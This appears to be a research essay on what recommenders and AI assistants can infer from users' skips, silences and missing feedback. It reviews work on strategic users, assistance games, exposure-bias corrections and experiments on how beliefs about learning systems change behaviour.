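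Better descriptions of users can even backfire. Suppose the service adds a fourth type of user, whose clicks match the horror fan's strategic clicks more closely than the "only horror" type's do, but whose recommendations she dislikes. Her old strategy now gets her the wrong feed, so she has to distort her clicks further, and the service may earn less than it did with three types.

Switching to a signal that users don't yet control works only temporarily. A platform that distrusts "likes" may start measuring how long people linger on each post, but once people find out, they will scroll differently. Delay doesn't help much either, in the researchers' view, because people think about where their behaviour will lead and care little about exactly when. The researchers recommend that platforms instead remove the motive to be strategic. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing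 by being strategic and receive at least some set level of benefit when they behave naively. They also suggest letting people choose between several algorithms, so that a user with two moods could switch feeds instead of hiding one mood.

### Skipping for other people's sake

So far each user has cared only about her own feed. But most recommenders also use one person's reactions to predict what similar people will like. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) report that 32 of the 100 people they surveyed had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. For example, someone who is curious about a video that mocks a classmate might still scroll past it to avoid helping it spread, in which case her skip is evidence of what she wants others to see.

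Fedorova and colleagues analyse the opposite tactic, in which users boost content that they think the algorithm suppresses. They represent tastes as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform can observe only part of the table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns. If a minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, the minority's patterns may all be too weak to be kept, and its members get popular items they don't want.

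Majority users can fix this by rating a niche item above what it is worth to them. They must exaggerate enough to push the minority's pattern over the threshold, but not so much that the platform mistakes them for minority users and recommends niche items to them. When they get it right, some users receive better recommendations and nobody receives worse ones. The platform also benefits, whether it wants accurate recommendations or more activity, even though the participants may see their actions as a protest.

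The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They altered the records of 80 percent of the readers with mainstream tastes so that each appeared to have read certain niche books, then trained a recommender on the altered data. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers, so the simulation is better evidence that the tactic can work than that it often works.

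Creators also adapt to recommenders. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect them to be more strategic than users. A change in what people skip may therefore also reflect a change in what creators make.

### Learners that expect a teacher

Robotics researchers have studied people as teachers who shape a machine's later behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot must infer this from her actions. Such games are now usually called assistance games, and Haupt and colleagues note that their model can be framed as one, with the recommender as the robot.

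In the 2016 paper's example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while a robot that doesn't know *θ* watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this at face value concludes that she favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Like the cat-video viewer, she holds back to shape what comes later. A robot that assumed she was naive would be slightly wrong about her tastes, but she would benefit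 from the mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave this way. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind. They found that the person's best strategy was to teach the robot, and that the robot achieved more for her when it interpreted her actions as teaching. Real people may not manage to teach optimally. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that doing so can be harder than doing the task well, because the teacher also has to consider how the robot learns.

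Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general method that covers information people reveal without meaning to. Suppose a robot can reach a door by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine. The robot can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet and that it should too, although nobody meant to teach it this. The inference assumes that people had reason to cross the room, just as a missing click is informative only if the user saw the item.

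To apply the recipe, a designer lists the options the person had and specifies what each would lead to, which the researchers call grounding. The probability that she chooses option *c* is then proportional to

exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*)))

Here *ψ*(*c*) is what the option leads to, *r* is the reward she gets from that, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option.

In the cat video example, what a designer should infer from a skip depends on the grounding. If *β* = 1 and the designer assumes that clicking leads to one video worth 1 and skipping leads to nothing, a viewer who likes the video is predicted to skip it only 27 percent of the time, so a skip is evidence that she doesn't like it. If the designer includes the ten later items, the totals are 4 for clicking and 5 for skipping, and the predicted skip rate rises to 73 percent, so a skip is what one would expect from someone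 who likes the video. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who gets the options or the model of the person wrong may end up with a worse account of what she wants than a designer could have written by hand.

They also suggest learning from the kind of feedback people choose. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen not to correct it. By the same reasoning, a user who closes a chat instead of complaining reveals something about how much she thought a complaint would achieve.

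### Mistaking the teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why it is risky for a robot to assume that people are teaching, even though a robot that expects a teacher does best when it has one. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, while a teacher will always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

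Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is allowed. If it takes her behaviour literally, seeing her on the pavement lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes she is teaching it, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is a bad mistake if she was only walking to work. A learner infers more from what people don't do when it has a stronger expectation that they are sending messages.

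Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both sides share the same payoff, a literal learner paired with a teacher does at least as well as a learner that expects teaching paired with someone who isn't teaching. Their proof starts from the fact that a person who teaches a literal learner does at least as well as one who merely acts, since otherwise she wouldn't teach. A literal learner is also the best partner for someone who merely acts, so a learner that expects teaching can do no better with that person and may do worse.

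Milli and Dragan then tested this with data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Some colours were safe and others lost them points, so avoiding a colour was evidence that it was dangerous. Some participants played only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would study their route, and they tended to visit more of the safe colours and loop over them. As the theorem predicts, the learner that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal learner even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest, with some evidence, that people differ in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces accuracy more for a learner that expects a particular style of teaching.

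The result suggests that recommenders should take some strategic skips at face value. A listener who skips a song to protect her feed expects the service to play fewer songs like it. If the service instead infers that she likes the song and plays more like it, she loses her means of controlling the feed. A service that treats every skip as a deliberate signal will also misread skips that happened for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call.

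In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend learners that expect to be taught. They imagine a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side. The robot estimates that she probably wants one at the side and one on top, and gives only 20 percent probability to the shape she actually wants.

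She wants both blocks at the side, so putting hers on top would spoil the shape. If she puts it at the side, a literal robot calculates that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time, and it raises the probability of her shape only to 33 percent. It then puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape, so neither move gets her what she wants. A robot that expects her to teach infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top, because that would have shown which shape she wanted. A block at the side must therefore mean that she wants both there. In the ideal case, where she always picks the better signal, the robot becomes certain at once.

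On this view, a learner that expects people to teach it is useful even if its picture of them is inaccurate, because they can correct it. The researchers support the argument with proofs and calculations for the block example, not with trials on people, so it doesn't settle Milli and Dragan's doubts about how real people teach. Their guarantee of the best possible outcome also applies only when the person loses nothing by sending the signal. The builder meets this condition because the block she places at the side is part of her shape anyway, but the listener who skips a song gives up hearing it. A "less like this" button that let the song keep playing would come closer to meeting the condition, provided the service treated it as a request about her feed and not as her opinion of the song.

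## What statistics can recover from missing actions

Most items a person never clicks are ones she never saw. A streaming service may stock 10,000 shows and put a few dozen in front of her on any evening, so its record of her is almost all zeros, few of which reflect a decision. This is exposure bias, in which a log doesn't separate what people like from what they happened to see.

### Zeros as weak evidence

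In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) describe a recommender they built from television viewing records. They explain that training only on the shows people watched fails because the model would have no examples of what a viewer might not want. The data therefore has to include zeros for unwatched shows, but a zero may mean only that the viewer had never heard of the show or was out when it was on.

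Their solution was to keep every zero and trust it very little. For each viewer and show, *r* is the number of times she watched it in full, and 0.7 means that she watched 70 percent of it. The model takes her preference *p* to be 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, with confidence

*c* = 1 + *αr*

Hu and colleagues got good results with *α* = 40, which sets confidence at 1 for a show with no recorded viewing and 41 for a show watched once in full. Training minimises the sum of *c* × (*p* − prediction)² over all viewers and shows, plus a term that discourages overfitting. The same error therefore adds 41 times as much to the sum for a show a viewer watched once in full as for one she didn't watch.

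Exposure still affects the result. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 viewers would enjoy each of two shows. Fifty of the viewers who would enjoy the first show come across it and watch it once, but only five do so for the second. If the model can't tell the viewers apart, its best prediction is the average of *p* weighted by confidence, which is 0.68 for the first show (2,050 out of 3,000) and 0.17 for the second (205 out of 1,200). The second show looks a quarter as appealing only because fewer viewers came across it. The formula gives every zero the same weight, whether the viewer saw the trailer each night or never heard of the show.

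### Weighting by the probability of observation

If a coin toss decided which ratings a service received, their average would be a fair estimate of what everyone thought. Real ratings are usually missing not at random, because whether someone rates a film depends partly on how much they like it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting. It estimates the probability *P* that the service would observe a given rating, then weights each observed rating by 1/*P*.

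A film has 100 viewers, of whom 50 would give it five stars and 50 would give it one. If 40 percent of its fans rate it but only 10 percent of its detractors do, the service receives 20 five-star ratings and five one-star ratings, which average 4.2. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's response rate makes each five-star rating count 2.5 times and each one-star rating count 10 times. The weighted data then contain 50 of each, and the average is 3, the same as if all 100 viewers had rated the film.

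Ignoring which ratings are missing can make the worse of two predictors look better. Schnabel and colleagues filled in every gap in a set of film ratings, so that they knew the right answers, then hid about 95 percent of the ratings in a realistic pattern. They compared two flawed predictors. The first predicted five stars for some films that people would give one star, and the second predicted five stars for equally many films that people would give four. The first predictor's true average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. In the visible ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, because people seldom rate films they hate. Weighting the visible ratings recovered the true figures.

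The researchers set the probabilities themselves in that test, but had to estimate them on real data. Weighting cut the mean squared error of predictions from 1.89 to 0.99 on Yahoo song ratings, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 on coat ratings they collected from 290 online workers. They estimated the Yahoo probabilities using a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs. For the coats, they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats, such as a shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the random sample may not explain all of the difference in improvement.

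Weighting is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. If a developer thinks that 20 percent of the film's detractors rate it, when the true figure is 10 percent, the detractors' five ratings stand for 25 people instead of 50, and the average comes out at 3.7. Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If each detractor had a 1 percent chance of rating the film, a single one-star rating would count 100 times, but the service would receive no ratings from detractors three times out of five. If detractors never rated films, no weight could represent them, so the method requires every probability to be above zero.

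### When only approval leaves a trace

A one-star rating records a complaint, but a log of clicks, plays or copied answers contains only signs of approval and gaps where users did nothing. Recommender developers working with such logs need the probability that someone interested in an item will interact with it, and they often estimate this from the item's popularity.

*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) identifies a flaw in this shortcut. Most people already know the popular items, so if one famous song gets ten times as many plays as another, the likely reason is that more people like it. Weighting by popularity would shrink this gap as if it came from exposure. Like the methods it criticises, the paper's own method assigns each item one probability for all users, so it can't represent a listener who skips a song she likes when others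 who like it would play it.

Wang and colleagues tested inverse weighting on simulated logs of which AI responses users copied. On one dataset, the weighted model explained 5.5 percent of the variation in users' true preferences, while a model that treated every missing copy as dislike explained 11.8 percent. On two other datasets, the weighted model did slightly better. Weighting changes how much each copy counts but still leaves every uncopied response labelled as a failure.

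Their own method instead estimates how likely it is that the user liked a response without copying it. If *y* is the probability that users like a response and *t* is the probability that they copy one they like, then

P(liked, given no copy) = *y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

If 80 percent of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, 67 percent of the users who don't copy it still like it. The model trains on the uncopied answer as two-thirds liked and one-third disliked, uses the result to improve its estimates of *y* and *t*, and repeats. On the first dataset, the method explained 31 percent of the variation. In a separate test, its advantage over treating silence as dislike was greatest when users acted on few of the responses they liked.

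Wang and colleagues prove that the training is unbiased if these estimated probabilities are correct. But the log contains direct evidence only of the product *yt*, the copying rate, which is 40 percent here. A 50 percent chance of liking the answer and an 80 percent chance of copying it if liked would produce the same rate. In that case, users would have liked only 17 percent of the uncopied answers. To choose between the two, the model needs another assumption, for example about how liking and copying vary with the text. The simulated results are encouraging, but they can't establish that real users fit the assumption.

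### Silent departures

The same kind of reasoning applies to abandoned conversations. Suppose 70 of 100 users are satisfied, and 60 percent of the satisfied users and 40 percent of the dissatisfied users leave silently. Then 42 satisfied users and 12 dissatisfied users leave silently. Only 22 percent of these 54 users are dissatisfied, so a pipeline that labels all 54 conversations as failures mislabels 42 of them.

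Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of dissatisfaction, given silence = odds among all users × (silence rate of the dissatisfied ÷ silence rate of the satisfied)

The answer is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who leave silently | Dissatisfied users who leave silently | Silent departures that are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 40% | 22% |
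| 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 30% | 80% | 23% |

Silence is evidence of dissatisfaction only if dissatisfied users are more likely than satisfied ones to leave silently. In the first row, silence is mild evidence of *satisfaction*, because only 22 percent of silent users are dissatisfied, compared with 30 percent of all users.

A log contains only the 54 percent total, not these inputs. Suppose instead that 40 percent of users were satisfied, and that 30 percent of satisfied users and 70 percent of dissatisfied users left silently. The total would still be 54 percent, but 78 percent of the silent users would be dissatisfied. Developers have to measure the rates another way, for instance by asking a sample of users as they leave.

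Each task needs its own set of rates, because people leave different tasks differently. Suppose half the conversations are quick look-ups and half are requests to draft a letter, and 70 percent of users are satisfied with each. Satisfied look-up users usually go once they have their fact, so 90 percent leave silently, while only 30 percent of satisfied drafting users do, because people who like a draft usually ask for changes. In both tasks, 40 percent of dissatisfied users leave silently. Combined, these conversations match the first row of the table exactly.

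A pipeline that treats silence as failure would estimate a success rate of 25 percent for look-ups and 67 percent for drafting, although users are equally happy with both. Collecting more conversations would only make those two wrong numbers more precise. Overall, 22 percent of users who leave silently are dissatisfied, but correcting both tasks with that figure wouldn't help, because the true share is 16 percent for look-ups and 36 percent for drafting. The correction would overstate failures in look-ups and understate them in drafting. These errors cancel in the product's overall average, but not in the individual responses a reward model learns from.

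### Two counts and three unknowns

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't remove the difficulty, because users decide whether to press them. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took about 10,000 AI responses that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62 percent counted as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to react to a bad response as to a good one. Thumbs-up made up 26 percent of the reactions. Weighting each topic by its share of the traffic raised the estimated share of good responses to 38 percent. This weighting corrects for some topics attracting more reactions than others, but not for unhappy users reacting more often than happy ones within a topic.

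The remaining error is hard to remove because the developer has only two counts for each topic, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the share of good responses, how often satisfied users react, and how often dissatisfied users react. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 80 percent of the responses were good, and 5 percent of satisfied users and 30 percent of dissatisfied users reacted. They would also result if only 40 percent were good and 10 percent of each group reacted.

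Morandi and Viswanathan compensate for the missing actions with rough assumptions about how users react, mainly that dissatisfied users react about 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones, and probably between 1.5 and 6 times. In the example with 1,000 responses, a ratio of 2.5 would imply that 62.5 percent were good, while ratios of 1.5 and 6 would imply 50 and 80 percent. In their simulation, these assumptions raised the estimate to 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 72 percent. When they repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval contained the true value every time.

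Part of this success comes from assumptions that suited the simulation. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to react, their method missed the true value by 12.5 points, while the plain average missed it by 2.5. A feedback dashboard alone can't supply the facts the method needs, although the researchers argue that any operator can read them there. It could show 60 thumbs-down and 40 thumbs-up whether 40 or 80 percent of the responses were good, depending on how much more often dissatisfied users react. To learn that, an operator needs some conversations whose quality is known from another source.

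Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried a correction of this kind on real conversations in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students rated 80 percent of an AI health coach's replies, and a model could predict moderately well which replies they would rate. At that rate, a typical weight is only about 1.25. If 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback, as Chang and colleagues report for chat, typical weights are between 33 and 100, and small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result.

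### Questions nobody sent

Self-censorship can remove whole questions from the log. Suppose people have 100 questions in mind, 40 of them sensitive. They send all 60 ordinary questions but only a quarter of the sensitive ones. Sensitive questions then make up 10 of the 70 in the log, or 14 percent, although they were 40 percent of what people wanted to ask.

If the developer knows that people send a quarter of their sensitive questions, counting each one in the log four times restores the 40 percent. But a developer who believed that people send half of them would get 25 percent, and one who believed that they send a tenth would get 63 percent. The developer can't tell from the log which fraction is right, because it doesn't include the questions people kept to themselves.

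Even a correct average rate of sending can give the wrong mix of questions. Of the 40 sensitive questions, perhaps 20 are mildly awkward and people send nine of them, while the other 20 are deeply shameful and people send one. Counting each sent question four times gives the right total, but it gives 36 awkward questions and four shameful ones, so the assistant's developers would think that shameful questions were rare. With a separate weight for each kind, the one shameful question would count 20 times. But if people decide independently and have a 5 percent chance of sending each shameful question, more than a third of such sets of 20 would produce none. No weight can recover a type of question that people never send, because any multiple of zero is zero.

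People who ask a sensitive question may want a different answer than people who avoid asking it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this confounding, because something about the user affects both what she asks and how she judges the answer. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favor jargon on those topics, which would serve a worried patient badly. Similarly, if only people who feel no shame about debt ask about it, the log contains no evidence of how an ashamed person would like the assistant to answer.

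Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well reward models generalise across such a gap. They used a dataset in which one set of labels favours helpful responses and another favours harmless ones, and trained models on data that paired each goal with only its own kind of prompt. The models predicted preferences well for the pairings they had been trained on. When a goal was paired with the other kind of prompt, their accuracy was just under 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mixed pairings.

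The researchers recommend assigning prompts to people at random. This removes the confounding, but the judges, like paid annotators, then don't need the answers themselves. Random assignment also can't supply a question that nobody thought to include. The experiment gave the models each judge's goal as an input, but a real log would rarely contain that goal.

### One log, two listeners

A service may be unable to determine what a listener likes even without any of these gaps, when it can confirm that she noticed every song it offered and has data on how often she plays each kind.

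Suppose she plays 12 percent of the film scores it offers. In a common model of choice,

P(play) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u* + *f*)))

Here *u* is what hearing the song is worth to her now, compared with skipping it, and *f* is what she expects playing it to do for her later recommendations. A rate of 12 percent means that *u* + *f* is about −2. This fits both a naive listener who dislikes film scores (*u* = −2, *f* = 0) and a strategic listener who enjoys them but fears a feed full of them (*u* = 1, *f* = −3). A longer log would give a more exact estimate of the sum but would not separate its parts, because both explanations predict the same data. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

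Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which is how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. They prove in their first theorem that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the person wants. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

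According to this theorem, the listener who skips film scores might hate them. She might also love them and systematically act against her own wishes, or want nothing at all and skip out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, doesn't help an observer choose between these. A sensible account of the listener consists of certain wants and a planner that pursues them fairly well. Reversing both gives her the opposite wants and a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed account predicts identical behaviour and takes hardly any more code. The account in which she wants nothing may be even shorter than the sensible one, because describing where human judgement goes wrong, and by how much, takes a lot of information.

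The first theorem is certain, but it relies on implausible planners. The claim about simplicity is less secure. It holds only for programming languages that the researchers consider reasonable, and they conjecture, based on informal arguments, that sensible accounts are more complex. A developer interpreting skips usually faces a narrower choice, between a naive listener and a strategic one. Both are plausible, which makes the choice harder than the extreme cases suggest.

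Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. One possible assumption is that people rarely act against their own interests when a choice is easy, and another is that people usually describe their tastes accurately when they are calm. A developer who adopts either has to justify it with something other than the log, because the log is equally consistent with the assumption being false.

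With modest assumptions, new data can distinguish the two listeners. Suppose the service stops learning from plays during some randomly chosen sessions and tells her so. If she believes it, *f* becomes zero in those sessions. The naive listener would still play 12 percent of the film scores, while the strategic one would play 73 percent. The comparison assumes that her enjoyment of a song doesn't depend on the session. It would also not detect skips made for self-control, like those of the viewer who feared watching six episodes.

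The service could also ask her about a few randomly chosen songs, with separate questions about whether she enjoys each one and whether she wants more like it. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that ratings of randomly chosen items are expensive and therefore scarce, but describes methods that use a small number of them to correct the weights on a much larger biased log. Cen and colleagues doubt that a platform can remove strategic behaviour from its existing data, because people behave strategically for many reasons and in many ways. On that view, a few direct questions may be a better use of money than another analysis of old skips, provided the listener trusts that her answers won't affect her feed. Otherwise, she has the same reason to distort her answers as she had to skip the songs.

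## Experiments on users who know a system is learning from them

A listener who rarely plays film scores may dislike them, or she may avoid them so that the system won't recommend more. Researchers can't tell which by collecting more of her listening history. They can instead change what people believe about the system while keeping the songs the same. If people then react differently, their reactions depend on something besides the songs. Cen and colleagues did this with a music player they built, in what they believe was the first experiment of its kind.

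### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, which left 657. About 70 percent of these used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week. The player had buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart a song, and a bar for jumping ahead. It drew songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres. Nothing a participant did affected which song came next, so the groups differed only in their instructions.

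The experiment had a three-by-two design. At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they were testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would use their behaviour to learn what the general public likes. Everyone then listened for five minutes, using the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They gave the rest no such information.

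The table compares the two informed groups with the uninformed one, and people who expected recommendations with people who did not.

| Behaviour | Told that likes matter | Told that listening time matters | Promised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No significant change | No significant change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping ahead | No significant change | No significant change | +6.9 |
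| Average time per song | No significant change | No significant change | Shorter |
| Variation in time between songs | Smaller, but not significant | Larger, but not significant | Smaller |

People who thought likes mattered rated (liked or disliked) 11.7 songs on average, while people who thought listening time mattered rated 6.4. The uninformed group rated about nine.

The most useful of these results for interpreting avoidance is the drop from nine to 6.4. The instructions about listening time didn't mention the buttons, and the songs came from the same pool, yet people pressed the buttons less. These listeners probably thought the buttons were no longer worth pressing. If so, people who use a player as they would use Spotify press "like" partly to inform the algorithm, because a press that only expressed pleasure wouldn't depend on what the algorithm measures. A pipeline that treats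 a missing like as a sign of dislike would tend to attribute the drop to the songs instead.

The evidence that people manage their listening time is weaker. The researchers expected participants who thought listening time mattered to stay longer with songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would make listening time vary more between songs. The variation did increase, but not significantly after the researchers corrected for testing many measures (*p* = 0.06). The information therefore had its clearest effect on the buttons, the easiest signal for a listener to change.

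Promising people recommendations made them move through the songs faster. The researchers interpret this as people giving up some enjoyment of the music to give the algorithm more reactions to learn from. Because people who move faster hear more songs in five minutes and have more to rate, the researchers also analysed ratings and quick skips per song, and report that this did not change their interpretation.

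### Strategy, habit or courtesy

People in experiments often do what they think the researcher expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who hears that the algorithm will use likes might take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain their main results.

The researchers point out that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose and so was unlikely to guess what they were comparing. But participants can try to be helpful without knowing about the other group. Someone who is told that researchers are testing an algorithm that learns her tastes may work harder to teach it out of courtesy, which would also produce more ratings, skips and clicks.

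Changes in behaviour that the instructions never mentioned are better evidence. Participants who expected recommendations paused or jumped ahead more often, though nobody had told them that this mattered. The drop in ratings among people who thought listening time mattered is also hard to explain as obedience. The researchers also cite as significant the reduced variation in listening time among people who thought likes mattered, but their corrected result for that measure has a *p* of 0.06, so it adds little.

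Finally, the researchers think a demand effect would be unlikely to vary with age as their result did. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips and older participants to make 1.3 more. This argument is weak, since younger and older people may have different ideas about how to be helpful. The researchers also moved the age boundary from the planned 25 to 35 because only 72 participants were under 25.

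Comparing frequent and infrequent Spotify users provides better support. The promise led frequent users to give 4.7 more ratings and infrequent users 1.5 more. This is what we would expect if people who value recommendations work harder to get good ones.

One result fits the researchers' model badly. In the model, users who will get no recommendations have no reason to care what the algorithm measures, so information about likes and listening time should have mattered mainly to the half who expected recommendations. The researchers found no significant difference between the halves, though with about 110 people in each of the six groups, they may have missed one. They suggest that planning ahead on such platforms may have become a habit that people follow even when they have nothing to gain. The same pattern would appear if participants were being courteous to the researchers.

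The experiment therefore does not show how much of the change came from self-interest. This affects how far the results apply outside the laboratory, where people act from habit but not out of courtesy to a researcher. Under all three explanations, though, people's reactions depended on their beliefs about the system as well as on the music.

### Did anyone skip a song they liked?

The experiment shows that behaviour depends on beliefs about the system, but it doesn't show that participants avoided songs they liked. The researchers had no record of what each participant privately thought of each song, so they couldn't compare opinions with behaviour. The songs were hits from 16 genres played at random, so most participants would have heard plenty they disliked, and the three extra quick skips may have been of those songs. The rating totals also combine likes and dislikes, so a rise could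 come from more likes, more dislikes or both.

In a free-text survey afterwards, one participant admitted giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. This is the clearest sign of a reaction that contradicted someone's taste, though it involved approving a disliked song rather than skipping a favourite. In answer to another question, 53 percent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted from one session to the next. But some of them had received neither the promise nor any information about the algorithm, and may only have been getting used to the player.

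To detect a listener avoiding a song she likes, an experimenter would need her honest opinion of it, given when she trusted that the algorithm would not receive it. The experiment would also have to last more than five minutes, and she would probably have to live with the resulting recommendations for some time. The researchers in this study told participants what the algorithm supposedly measured, whereas users of real services have to guess.

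### Chatbots that remember

There are few randomised experiments on assistants, and most test something slightly different. Nobody appears to have told a random half of an assistant's users that their messages would train it and then compared what the two halves typed. Experiments on assistants' memory come closer, because memory gives people a similar reason to be careful: what they type today may affect later conversations.

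*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about relationships. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, another's received a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone had completed beforehand.

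The researchers counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, including feelings, experiences, opinions and facts. The count rose from day to day in every group, but faster with memory, by about 0.1 a day. Over the whole study it averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.052). People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did.

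The chatbot's memory thus did not appear to make people more guarded, and it may have led them to share more, since a chatbot that brings up an earlier conversation makes it easy to continue. However, the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to say that it had a summary, so people could learn of its memory only from hints in its replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how memory affects a conversation than of what people withhold when they know that a system keeps their words. People who dislike sharing personal details may also have dropped out at the questionnaire.

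The chatbot with memory was also instructed to personalise its replies, and the plain one was not. Users of the chatbot with memory were already less inclined to follow its advice after the first day, when it had nothing to remember. Some of the other differences between the groups may therefore also come from those instructions.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) is the closest test of how people behave when they expect an assistant to remember, because it varied what the chatbot told people about its memory. In the study, 127 people in the United States held two short chats with a chatbot about a day apart. It introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared, and to the other as a companion that would remember and get to know them. One chat asked about loneliness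 and lost relationships, and the other about interests such as films and cooking. The software logged every message in both groups, despite what the first group was told.

When the questions were about loneliness, people were more comfortable with the chatbot that promised to forget (5.98 on a seven-point scale) than with the one that promised to remember (5.53). The gap was clear only when these questions came on the first day. When people had talked about their interests first, the gap was not significant, and they enjoyed the second chat more with the chatbot that promised to remember. A promise to remember may therefore deter people most when a chatbot asks personal questions before they have got to know it.

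The effect on how much people typed is less certain. On the questions about loneliness, they wrote an average of 86 words to the forgetful chatbot and 73 to the one that remembered. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from about 30 fewer words with the remembering chatbot to three more, which is compatible with a substantial effect or none.

Word counts are also a poor measure of self-censorship. Cox and colleagues did not inspect the messages, so they could not tell whether someone had replaced a painful story with a bland one of the same length. Some participants described similar changes that would barely affect a word count. One who talked to the remembering chatbot kept some answers about personal relationships vague, and another left out names and anything else identifiable.

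The two chatbots differed in character as well as memory, since one was a "stranger" and the other a "companion". A label alone can affect how people respond. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots with the same script. They wrote longer responses to the one introduced as human, although most suspected that both were chatbots. People's comfort with Cox and colleagues' stranger may therefore be partly due to its character.

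Other recent experiments vary how much control people have over what they disclose. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Some could not edit the transcript afterwards, some could edit it freely, and others could edit it with help from an AI. Editing with AI help reduced the identifying information people disclosed. An ordinary chat log may therefore contain details that the user would have removed if someone had pointed them out.

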